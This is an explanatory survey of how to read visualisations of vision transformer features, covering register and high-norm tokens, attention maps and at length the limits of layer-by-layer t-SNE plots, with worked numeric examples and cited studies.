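In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) report a sharper difference in role between register tokens and high-norm patch tokens. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into a few active features from a large learned set, to layer 8 of DINOv2-small. Register features mostly matched objects and other high-level concepts, while features from high-norm tokens matched textures and backgrounds. Switching off the five most active features reduced similarity to the original representation by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm tokens.

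There are two reasons to doubt this contrast. First, switching off the five least active register features had nearly the same effect, 47.05%, so the drop depended little on what the features represented. Second, DINOv2-small has no distinct group of high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of its tokens with the highest norms, which were probably fairly ordinary. The result is therefore weak evidence about the tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in much larger models.

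### Bright spots that are not the object

A bright spot on a map can mark a patch where the network stores information about the whole image. If the class token attends strongly to a patch of empty sky, it may be collecting information about a nearby aircraft. Jiang and colleagues showed this especially clearly by moving the spot without changing the photograph.

A bright spot in an attention map may also contribute less than its brightness suggests, because the map shows only the attention weights. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens stood out in the queries and keys, which set those weights, but not in the values, which carry the content.

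The risk is greatest for attention maps and rollout. A patch-decoding map normally applies E after the final normalisation, which removes most differences in token length, so a high-norm token should not look bright because of its length alone. It could still score highly if it encodes class information. The effect on the whole map is hard to predict, and Schaffer and colleagues found that registers did not consistently make such maps favour the object.

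A clean attention map can also mislead. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. In the last layer of the two smaller models, the class token attended mainly to patches. In the two larger ones, it attended more to the registers, which don't appear in a heatmap over the image. For one image in the largest model, they compared what the class token collected from the patches alone with what it collected from patches and registers together. The cosine similarity was −0.0092, so the two vectors were practically unrelated, and the tidy attention map showed almost nothing about what the class token had collected. Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows a mismatch this large.

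Not every misleading spot comes from a high-norm token. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to the class token falls inside the box around the object. In the original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, it did so in only 45.3% of images, compared with 71.1% for a convolutional network trained the same way. Adding registers to an OpenCLIP vision transformer lowered the figure from 39.8% to 37.6%. Plotting the token norms next to a map, preferably at several layers, can therefore identify some misleading spots, but spots without high norms may also be misleading.

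### Normalisation before attention

The similarity between the class token and patch tokens also depends on where in a block one saves the vectors. Marouani and colleagues measured cosine similarities before and after each step of DINOv2-large, averaged over all its blocks and 1,000 images. The attention step made the class token and the patches more similar, while the layer normalisation just before it reduced their similarity to nearly zero. Patches stayed similar to one another.

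Layer normalisation can make the class token and patch tokens less similar even though it applies the same weights to every token. It rescales each token, then multiplies each of the token's numbers by a learned weight. Ignoring the rescaling, a class token (3, 3, 0) and a patch token (3, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 9/18, or 0.5, which comes entirely from the first number. If the learned weight for that number is close to zero, the similarity nearly disappears. Marouani and colleagues found that real tokens have a comparable structure, with some dimensions large only for patches or only for the class token, especially in deeper layers.

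They take this as a sign that the two kinds of token need different treatment. Giving each kind its own normalisation weights raised the average score for outlining objects and regions from 64.5 to 65.6, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. The improvement supports their view, but it doesn't show why the original network separates the tokens.

A map of each patch's similarity to the class token may look quite different before and after this normalisation, even though the network has processed no new information in between.

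### What this could do to a t-SNE plot

High-norm tokens could also form their own group in a t-SNE plot of patch tokens, but this is an inference, because the experiments above do not test it with t-SNE. The closest support comes from Lu and colleagues, who describe these tokens as statistical outliers and report that standard clustering methods can pick them out soon after they form.

Lappe and Giese give another reason to expect it. In the largest DINOv2 model, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images. They cite an earlier finding that high-norm patch tokens are also extremely similar across images. A few very large dimensions produce this similarity, and the normalisation before attention shrinks them, so the tokens can still contain information specific to each image.

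Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that high-norm tokens have a length of 500 and a cosine similarity of 0.9989, and that ordinary tokens have a length of 55. Two high-norm tokens are then about 23 apart, while every ordinary token is at least 445 away from them. Because t-SNE tends to keep close neighbours together, high-norm tokens from photographs of cats and trucks would probably form one tight group unrelated to class. Saving the same tokens after normalisation might instead place them in the cat and truck groups, since they contain more class information than most patches.

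High-norm tokens could also affect plots with one dot per image if each dot is the average of the image's patch tokens. With 256 patches, six high-norm tokens of length 500 would add a vector of length about 12 to the average, and two would add one of length about 4. Images could then separate partly by their number of high-norm tokens, which may depend more on the amount of plain background than on the class. Colouring the dots by norm, or by the number of high-norm tokens, would help reveal either effect.

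## t-SNE plots of patch features, layer by layer

A layer-by-layer t-SNE figure usually shows the same images or patches in one plot for each of several layers, coloured by class. The colours tend to mix in the early plots and separate in the later ones. t-SNE normally lays out each plot from scratch, and the way it places the points limits what one can compare between plots, even though the row looks like a continuous sequence of the classes moving apart.

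### From distances to affinities

The method first turns the distances between the original vectors into affinities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant points. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, define the affinity of point i for point j as

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point except i, so the affinities of each point add up to 1. The exponential is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on point i, and σᵢ is its width.

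Suppose a point has three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and σ is 1. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, and dividing each by their sum, 0.753, gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The last neighbour is three times as far away as the first, but its affinity is more than 50 times smaller.

The user doesn't set σ directly but chooses a perplexity, which is defined as

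perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the affinities, which measures how evenly they are spread. In the example, H is about 0.79 and the perplexity is about 1.7. The perplexity would be 3 if all three neighbours had equal affinities, and 1 if one neighbour had all the affinity, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. For each point separately, the program searches for the σ that gives the requested perplexity. To reach a perplexity of 2 in the example, σ must rise to about 1.16, which changes the affinities to about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. Points in sparse regions get wider Gaussians than points in dense regions.

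The two affinities of a pair can differ, so the method combines them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

where n is the number of points. This matters most for outliers. Other points have almost no affinity for an outlier, but its own affinities still add up to 1, so it keeps enough weight to influence where its dot goes.

### From affinities to a picture

The dots in the plane have affinities too, but these come from a Student-t distribution, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian:

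qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

Here yᵢ is the position of dot i, and the sum runs over all pairs of dots. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this distribution because a plane has too little room. Eleven points can be equidistant in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. A plot that kept small distances accurate would therefore have to place moderately distant points much too far out. With a Gaussian in the plane, each of these points would exert a slight pull, and together these pulls would crush the clusters into the middle.

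The Student-t distribution stretches the larger distances in the plot. The three neighbours are originally at distances 1, 2 and 3. If we consider only this point's own affinities and place the first neighbour at distance 1, we have to place the second at 2.8 and the third at 10.4 to keep the same ratios between affinities. Much of the white space in a t-SNE plot comes from this stretching.

The method then moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of affinities:

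cost = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each term is weighted by the original affinity, so the cost is high when close neighbours end up far apart in the plot and low when distant points end up close together. This is why t-SNE is better at keeping neighbours together than at representing large distances.

In the original procedure, the dots start at random positions close to the centre and move in 1,000 small steps. For the first 50 steps, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by 4. This "early exaggeration" pulls neighbours into tight groups with empty space between them, so whole groups can move past one another. The final layout is a local minimum, which means no small movement of the dots would improve it, and a different start can lead to a different layout.

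A t-SNE plot can separate classes without a neural network, even though t-SNE ignores class labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton applied a variant of t-SNE to the raw pixels of handwritten digits, and the ten digits formed clearly separate groups. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest dot in the plot had an error rate of 5.13%, compared with 5.75% when it used the nearest image in the original pixels. With images this simple, a plot of a network's input could show separate classes before any layer has processed it.

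### An early and a late layer in DeCAF

Comparing layers this way goes back at least to Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*. They studied a convolutional network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on ImageNet. They plotted validation images as dots, using features from the first pooling layer, which summarises the output of the first convolution, in one plot and from the second-to-last hidden layer in the other. They coloured the dots by broad groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, because a thousand classes would be hard to tell apart by colour. The groups were clearly separated in the late layer but not in the early one.

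The late layer also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, a photograph dataset the network had not been trained on. Two older kinds of hand-designed image features did not separate the broad groups on ImageNet, though their plots did contain other clusters, so t-SNE does not automatically separate broad groups. Separating broad groups is still a weaker result than separating classes, since a layer could distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without distinguishing a chair from a table.

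Donahue and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could use features from different layers. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, logistic regression scored 63.3% with the fifth layer, 84.3% with the sixth (the late layer in the plots) and 84.9% with the seventh. They did not test earlier layers, which they thought unlikely to contain richer information about meaning. The scores are therefore evidence that class information becomes easier to read between the fifth and sixth layers, but the only evidence for the contrast with the first layer is the plots.

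### Patches of a dog and a cat

Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, applied t-SNE to the patch tokens of a pretrained vision transformer classifier. They first plotted the 196 patches of a single image of a dog and a cat, one dot per patch, at layers 0 (the patch encoding before the first block), 6 and 11. The dog patches and cat patches formed increasingly separate groups with depth. The same happened when they joined four photographs into one input image. At the last layer, the class token attended more to patches on the objects than to other patches.

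These plots suggest that patches of the same object become more alike. They are weaker evidence about class, because all the dog patches come from the same dog. Those patches share fur colour, lighting and a part of the image, and the network could group them by any of these. Joining four photographs doesn't solve this, since each photograph still has its own region of the input. A stronger test would use many photographs and check whether patches from different dogs cluster together.

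Nguyen and colleagues attribute the grouping to attention. If each token becomes a weighted average of all tokens, and similar tokens attend more to each other, similar tokens become even more similar. They prove a version of this for a simplified network with a single attention head, in which the average replaces the old token. In that network, the largest distance between any two tokens can never grow. Real blocks add the attention output to the old token and then apply an MLP, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. The proof also concerns the size of the groups, which t-SNE tends to hide.

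### Registers and patch tokens in HyperDiT

He, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar series of plots for HyperDiT, a diffusion transformer that generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. One part of the network processes 256 patch tokens and 256 registers for each image. A separate training loss pushes the registers to match DINOv2's features. The patch tokens have no such target because they already have to represent the noisy image.

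For the plots, He and colleagues picked 10 ImageNet classes at random and took 160 images from each. They saved the patch tokens and registers at blocks 0, 4, 8 and 12, then applied k-means and then t-SNE to each kind of token separately. K-means divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters, here 10, by repeatedly assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres. The patch tokens stayed mixed in all four plots. The registers were mixed at block 0 but formed increasingly distinct clusters in later blocks. He and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the registers become less noisy and more meaningful as they pass through the network.

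The contrast suggests that the two kinds of token become organised differently, but it doesn't show that HyperDiT learned to separate the classes on its own. DINOv2's features already separate ImageNet classes well, so registers trained to match them should too. HyperDiT's generation is also conditioned on an input, which for ImageNet is normally the class label. If the label was supplied when the tokens were saved, some of the separation could come directly from it.

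The clusters may not correspond to classes. Each register has its own learned starting value, and Lappe and Giese found that one of DINOv2's registers was almost identical across images. If a dot is a single register, a cluster could consist of registers with the same role in many images. There are 10 clusters and 10 classes, but k-means doesn't use the labels, so a cluster can contain several classes. He and colleagues don't specify whether the colours represent clusters or classes.

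They also trained versions of the model with the DINOv2 loss applied to different tokens and measured FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). FID was 5.64 without the loss, 4.92 with the loss on the patch tokens and 4.27 with the loss on the registers, which supports using registers to improve the images. A t-SNE plot of the patch tokens from the version with the loss on those tokens would be a useful control, because it would help show whether the clusters follow the loss or depend on something special about registers.

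The plots also end at block 12, but the HyperDiT models with at least 12 blocks have 24 or 28 in total. The patch tokens could become more organised in the later blocks.

### What one dot stands for

The dots in similar-looking t-SNE plots can represent very different things. In *DeCAF* each dot is an image, while in Nguyen and colleagues' plots it is a patch. In *Transformer in Transformer*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2021) plotted the 384 feature maps from block 12 of two vision transformers. Each dot represents the values of one of the 384 numbers in a token across all patches. The dots for their own model are more varied than those for DeiT-S, and they conclude that their model has richer features. Such a plot doesn't directly show class information, because its dots don't belong to classes.

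Plotting the average of each image's patches instead of the individual patches has a large effect, even though both plots use the same patch vectors. Suppose the patches of two classes differ by 2 on average along some direction, and individual patches vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 3. The classes overlap heavily in a plot of patches. If the patches vary independently, averaging the 196 patches of each image reduces the standard deviation by a factor of 14, to about 0.2, and the classes separate cleanly. Patches of the same image are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a plot of image averages can still show clear clusters at a layer where a plot of patches shows none.

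Averaging patch features also mixes the object with its surroundings. If a cow covers 40 of 196 patches and the rest are grass, grass makes up about 80% of the average. Images could then group by background, which often correlates with class. Plotting the class token instead avoids the averaging, but shows only the information that has reached that token by that layer.

A third option is to plot cluster centres, such as the k-means centres of each image's patches. This reduces the number of dots but removes the spread within each cluster, which readers need to judge whether clusters overlap. A centre that represents three patches also looks the same as one that represents a hundred.

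The HyperDiT paper doesn't specify whether its t-SNE plots show single tokens or combine the tokens from each image. For each kind of token, there would be 409,600 dots if each token were plotted separately and 1,600 if each image's tokens were combined.

### Labels for background patches

Class labels usually describe whole images, so the simplest way to colour the patches in a t-SNE plot is to give each one the label of its image. A patch of grass behind a cow is then labelled "cow", and a similar patch behind a dog is labelled "dog". At an early layer these two patches should lie close together, so the plot will show mixed colours even if the patches on the animals separate perfectly.

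An image's label may fit its background patches in some layers but not others. In the ViT-B/16 that Ghiasi and colleagues studied, class information reaches most patch tokens only in the last block. If each patch is labelled with its image's class, the plot could therefore show much clearer class clusters at that block because the background patches have taken in class information, even if the patches on the object have changed little. The plot would look the same if the network had only just recognised the object.

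With object outlines, one can colour background patches grey or leave them out. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) removes background tokens, then projects the remaining patches from images of one class with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. Leaving out the background makes the object patches easier to compare, but it also removes the evidence that class information has spread to background patches. Showing both versions would help separate the two effects.

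### Processing before t-SNE

Researchers often shorten the vectors before running t-SNE. Van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce all their data to 30 dimensions, which saves time and removes some noise. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they relate to class. If lighting and position account for most of the variation at an early layer, a small but consistent difference between classes may be lost before t-SNE starts. A linear probe on the full vectors could still find it. Donahue and colleagues instead projected their longest features onto 512 random directions, which roughly preserves all distances and doesn't favour high-variation directions.

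*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this step can matter. The researchers wanted to group attention heads by how patches attend to one another. For 196 patches, each head has 38,416 attention weights per image. Applying t-SNE to these weights did not clearly separate different patterns, and shrinking them first with pooling or PCA barely helped. The researchers then set the strongest weights (the top 1%, for example) to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the result. A t-SNE plot of the compressed vectors had obvious clusters.

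The heads showed recognisable patterns when inspected, such as each patch attending to itself, so these clusters were not just an accident of processing. But the earlier plots would have suggested that no such groups existed. Patch vectors may likewise contain clusters that a plot doesn't show, because plain distances don't bring them out.

Using k-means only to colour the dots doesn't move them, but the colours then come from the same distances as the layout, so some agreement between the two is expected. The clusters may also reflect something other than class. In one image from *Seeing without Looking* (2026), k-means clusters of a visual encoder's patch tokens formed connected regions at early layers and scattered ones later. The early clusters probably reflect local appearance and position, which patches from many classes can share.

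### Perplexity, starting layout and seed

The original paper describes t-SNE as fairly robust to the choice of perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50. In Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson show that the choice can matter more than this suggests. When they plotted two widely separated clusters and varied only the perplexity, both clusters were visible between 5 and 50, though with very different shapes. At 2, small local variations dominated the plot, and at 100, which was too large for the number of points, the clusters merged.

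openTSNE's *Parameter guide*, the documentation of a widely used program, compares perplexities of 30 and 500 on a large dataset. The higher value shows the overall arrangement better but can hide local detail.

Each image yields 196 or 256 patches, so at a perplexity of 30, a patch's effective neighbours can all come from its own image. The plot may then split into islands that each represent one photograph, or one region of a photograph, even if patches of the same class are somewhat similar across images. Colouring the dots by image would show whether this has happened, and plotting only a few patches from each image would reduce the effect.

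The starting layout mainly affects how the clusters are arranged. In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) generated 15,500 points in 50 dimensions, with 15 types in three larger groups of five. With a perplexity of 30 and a random start, t-SNE showed all 15 types and correctly drew ten as isolated and five as partly overlapping. But the positions of the isolated types depended mostly on the random seed.

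On average, the t-SNE plot kept only 23% of each type's four nearest types before projection among its four nearest, compared with about 29% for a random arrangement. A PCA plot kept all of them, although it showed no structure within the three groups. Even the closest neighbours are less reliable than the t-SNE plots suggest. On average, t-SNE kept only 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, though PCA kept almost none.

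Kobak and Berens recommend starting t-SNE from the first two PCA components instead of random positions. In their tests, this improved the overall arrangement without making local neighbourhoods worse, and it gave the same result every time. They also recommend combining a perplexity of 30 with one equal to about 1% of the number of points, and using larger steps for large datasets. With well over 100,000 points, as a plot of all 409,600 HyperDiT registers would have, the usual settings can split a continuous cluster into several pieces.

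Changing the random seed doesn't always change a t-SNE plot much. In the Distill article's example of points arranged along a knot, five runs at a perplexity of 2 gave two circles and three layouts with different false breaks, while at 50 all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotation or reflection. Running a plot several times is an easy way to check its stability. He and colleagues give no perplexity, starting layout or seed for the HyperDiT plots, so it is hard to judge how stable their clusters are.

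### Why separate plots are not comparable

If the "dog" cluster is at the upper left for layer 6 and at the lower right for layer 11, that doesn't mean anything moved within the network. t-SNE's loss depends only on the distances between dots, so rotating, mirroring or shifting the whole plot leaves the loss unchanged. The axes have no meaning, and the arrangement of the clusters can depend on the random seed. Using the same seed for every layer gives the dots the same starting positions, but they can still end up in different places. Starting from PCA doesn't fully solve the problem either, because each layer has its own principal components, and their signs are arbitrary.

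Cluster size is also a poor guide to how spread out the features are. In another Distill demonstration, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but they looked about the same size in the plot. This happens because t-SNE sets σ separately for each point. If we double the distances in the earlier example, the squared distances become 4, 16 and 36. At the same perplexity, the program doubles σ to 2, and the affinities are again 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A class could therefore become much more compact between two layers without its cluster shrinking in the plot.

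The width of the gaps between clusters is unreliable too. "How to Use t-SNE Effectively", an article in Distill, uses three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this difference well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good picture. The right perplexity for one layer may also be wrong for the next, because layers can differ in the number and size of their natural groups.

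A more basic problem with gaps is that adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the result of t-SNE unchanged, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For example, squared distances of 101, 104 and 109 give exactly the same affinities as 1, 4 and 9, because the added 100 cancels when t-SNE normalises the affinities. But the distances themselves have gone from 1, 2 and 3 to about 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4, so the three neighbours are now almost equally far away. If a layer adds variation to every vector that is unrelated to class and about equally large for all pairs, the classes become much less distinct relative to the total distances, while the plot hardly changes.

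Positions are the easiest of these to make more comparable. Kobak and Berens aligned plots of two sets of mouse brain cells by placing the cells of the second set near similar cells in the first plot and running t-SNE from there. This is simpler for the layers of a network because the same images or patches occur at every layer, so each plot can start from the finished layout of the previous one. A cluster is then easier to follow from plot to plot, but its size and the gaps around it are still not comparable. The shared start could also preserve an arrangement that the later layer doesn't support. Running the series once from the first layer and once from the last would show which parts of the arrangement depend on the starting point. Fitting one projection to all the layers together avoids separate layouts but has other problems.

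## What separated clusters in a t-SNE plot do and do not show

Separate clusters of cats and dogs in a t-SNE plot of layer 11 suggest that most vectors have close neighbours from their own class. The clusters are poor evidence of how far apart the classes are, because t-SNE can produce the same plot from data in which a cat image's vector is almost as close to the dog vectors as to the other cat vectors.

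### The silhouette score

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which doesn't require a plot. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group. Let b be its average distance to the points of another group, choosing the group for which this average is smallest. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a dataset is the average over all points. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. A score of 0 means that the points are on average as close to another group as to their own, and a negative score means that they are closer to the other group.

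If the squared distance is 1 between two cat images, 1 between two dog images, and 9 between any cat and any dog, the corresponding distances are 1, 1 and 3. Every point then has a silhouette score of (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67.

The score describes the network's features only if it is calculated from the original vectors. Calculating it from the dots in a t-SNE plot can give a very different result.

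### Different data behind the same plot

As noted earlier, t-SNE ignores any constant C added to every squared distance d². The proof takes one line:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

The two datasets therefore have the same affinities at any given σ, so the search for the requested perplexity ends at the same σ for both. The later steps use only the affinities, so every possible t-SNE layout has the same loss for both datasets.

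Adding 100 to the squared distances in the example makes them 101 and 109, which correspond to distances of about 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. But with σ = 1, each cat's affinity is still 0.96 for the other cat and 0.02 for each dog, so the plot is identical.

Real data can have such distances. We can produce them by giving each of the four points its own new coordinate, set to √50 for that point and 0 for the others. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 to their squared distance. The new coordinates add a lot of variation unrelated to cats or dogs, and t-SNE doesn't show it.

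Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so the order of the neighbours stays the same. Each cat's nearest neighbour is still the other cat, because 101 is less than 109. A k-NN classifier that compares the points with one another therefore makes the same predictions as before.

Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that, for any dataset with a positive silhouette score, there are datasets with every smaller positive score that have exactly the same t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score close to 0.

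They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances, added 1 to each, and used classical multidimensional scaling to find points with the new distances. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were hard to tell apart. The impostor's distances had the same rank order as the real ones, but its silhouette score was much lower.

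An exact impostor can need almost as many dimensions as there are points, which here would be up to 2,637, while a ViT-B/16 token has only 768. But ordinary noise has nearly the same effect. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the dimension rose, but the plots hardly changed.

This happens because independent noise in many dimensions adds almost the same amount to every squared distance. In 768 dimensions, if that amount averages 100, it varies by only about 5 from pair to pair. The two kinds of pair in the example differ by 8, so a larger sample with the same distances would probably still form two clusters in the plot.

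Using PCA to reduce the vectors' dimensions before t-SNE breaks the exact equality, since PCA can discard some of the added variation, but the problem remains. In tests on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots after PCA. UMAP, a related method that also works from a graph of near neighbours, doesn't solve the problem either. It placed the clusters of the impostor cells differently but gave much the same overall picture.

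### What this implies for transformer layers

Bergam and colleagues did not test vision transformers. If their findings extend to these models, a layer that adds variation unrelated to class, such as pose or lighting, can make the classes much less distinct while the plot hardly changes.

Conversely, if a later block removed the extra variation, the silhouette score could rise from 0.04 to 0.67, as in the cat and dog example, while the plot again stayed the same. A series of plots could therefore leave out much of the change that leads to neural collapse, in which the vectors of each class shrink towards their mean.

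Of the measures of class information at a layer, k-NN accuracy is closest to what a t-SNE plot shows, because both depend on which vectors are neighbours and not on how large the gaps are. Unlike the plot, k-NN accuracy gives a number that one can compare between layers, and it doesn't depend on a random layout.

The network may still be able to use class information when the silhouette score is low, because the next matrix can discard the directions that encode pose and lighting, just as a linear probe can. Bergam and colleagues note that t-SNE is unaffected by a constant shift, which may help it filter out high-dimensional noise.

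### Small changes that rearrange the plot

Very similar data can also give very different plots. A t-SNE plot doesn't change when all the squared distances between points are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant. Dividing the squared distances in the example by 1,000 and then adding 1 makes them 1.001 within the pairs and 1.009 between them. The four points are now almost equally far apart, with a silhouette score of 0.004, but the plot is the same.

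Every layout that t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can also come from points that are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points. They changed the squared distances by no more than 1% and obtained a range of very different plots.

The result means that a clear pattern can depend on very small differences in distance. It doesn't mean that random noise will usually produce neat classes, because these changes were chosen deliberately. If the distances at an early layer are all similar, running t-SNE again on slightly different images would help check whether that layer's clusters are stable.

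Adding a single point can make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but not from a PCA plot. The effect on t-SNE persisted with 5,000 points.

The added point has such a large effect because, in many dimensions, the mean is the nearest neighbour of almost every point. If each coordinate varies independently around the mean with variance 1, a point's squared distance to the mean is about 2,000. Two such points vary independently, so the squared distance between them is about 4,000. The mean therefore takes up much of the affinity that would otherwise hold each cluster together.

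A lower perplexity makes this worse. At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that adding one point can then make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters at all.

The effect was weaker in vectors that the language model RoBERTa computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points halved the silhouette score of the articles in the plot. Each artificial point was the average of a cluster centre and ten random articles, so it lay between articles on different topics.

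Adding a point to a t-SNE plot could change the clusters, because t-SNE lays out all the points together. For instance, the mean of all the tokens, added to mark the centre of the data, could alter the clusters it was meant to help explain. Nobody seems to have tried this with image patches, but the possibility suggests some caution about adding extra points.

Conversely, t-SNE tends to hide distant outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the largest distance between those points (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). They prove that in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier was in the original data. In practice, it was rarely above 0.2.

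An outlier always has a minimum share of the total affinity in the original data, but its share in the plot falls towards zero as its dot moves away from the others. t-SNE pulls the dot back to reduce this mismatch.

In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA separated most of them. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles did not break up the topic clusters, because t-SNE fitted the outliers in around them.

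A t-SNE plot may not show how unusual high-norm tokens are. If a sample contained only one, t-SNE might place it at the edge of an ordinary cluster. If several formed their own island, the island's position would indicate little about how much they differed from other tokens.

### When real clusters appear, and when they vanish

There are also mathematical results in favour of t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, show that if the data are clustered in a certain sense, the dots of each cluster contract into a small ball during early exaggeration. For n points, they require every pair in the same cluster to satisfy

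pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10 · n · cluster size)

If each point divided its affinity evenly among its own cluster, pᵢⱼ would be about 1 / (n · cluster size). The condition therefore requires every pair in a cluster to have at least a tenth of that share. The dots must also start close together, and the step size must suit the strength of the exaggeration.

Under these conditions, the width of each cluster in the plot shrinks exponentially until it is at most

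c · h · (α · Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n)

Here c is a constant, h is the step size and α is the exaggeration factor. The sum is a point's total affinity for all the other clusters, and the smaller it is, the more tightly the cluster contracts. Separate clusters could still overlap, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with a random start.

They conclude that the number of separate clusters in the plot is a lower bound on the number in the data. This holds only if the data meet their condition, so one can't use this result to find out whether the data are clustered.

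The guarantee is consistent with the impostor data because its condition depends on affinities, not distances, and an impostor has exactly the same affinities as the original data. If the original data meet the condition, so does an impostor with a silhouette score close to 0. So t-SNE can reliably show clusters of mutual neighbours without showing how far apart they are.

Arora, Hu and Kothari proved a similar guarantee in 2018 with conditions on the distances themselves. Each cluster must be roughly spherical, meaning that no two of its points are much closer than a typical pair. Points in different clusters must also be farther apart than the typical distance within a cluster, by a margin that grows with the number of points. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) restates these conditions and tests both guarantees.

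None of the datasets that Yang and colleagues tested met the conditions of either guarantee. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster had too little affinity to meet Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. This is probably because t-SNE gives each point a limited number of effective neighbours. At a perplexity of 30, most pairs in a class of 1,000 images will have almost no affinity, even if the class is compact.

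t-SNE can work on data that doesn't meet the conditions of the existing proofs. Handwritten digits don't meet them, yet they are one of the method's best-known successes. The proofs don't explain why t-SNE works on digits, and they probably don't cover most plots of transformer features either.

Yang and colleagues also found five datasets whose clusters t-SNE did not show, including radar profiles of forests, measurements of a million cells and simulated particle collisions. In each dataset, the strong affinities were concentrated within known groups, so information about the groups was available to t-SNE. But the plots looked like a ball, a tangle or a diamond broken into many small pieces.

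Tests on the three smallest datasets used perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other ways of minimising the loss. These often reached a lower loss but did not show clearer clusters. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show the clusters, although its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than t-SNE's own. t-SNE therefore failed to show the clusters at least partly because of the loss it minimises, so running it for longer would not necessarily help.

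The smallest of the five datasets had 58,000 points, whereas the HyperDiT plots have only 1,600 if each dot is an image. Such failures may be less common with so few points. Still, a plot without clusters is weak evidence that a layer has no class structure, especially if the plot shows every patch of every image.

### The dispute over cell data

Biologists have argued about these plots the most, because they use them to identify cell types from the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that t-SNE and UMAP plots distort the data so much that they are "counter-productive" for exploring it.

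They first used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, to compare each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. The average was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. Distances between cell types were also unreliable. Their rankings in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data.

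To show how arbitrary t-SNE and UMAP plots could be, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping some of the original distances. The elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within cell types better.

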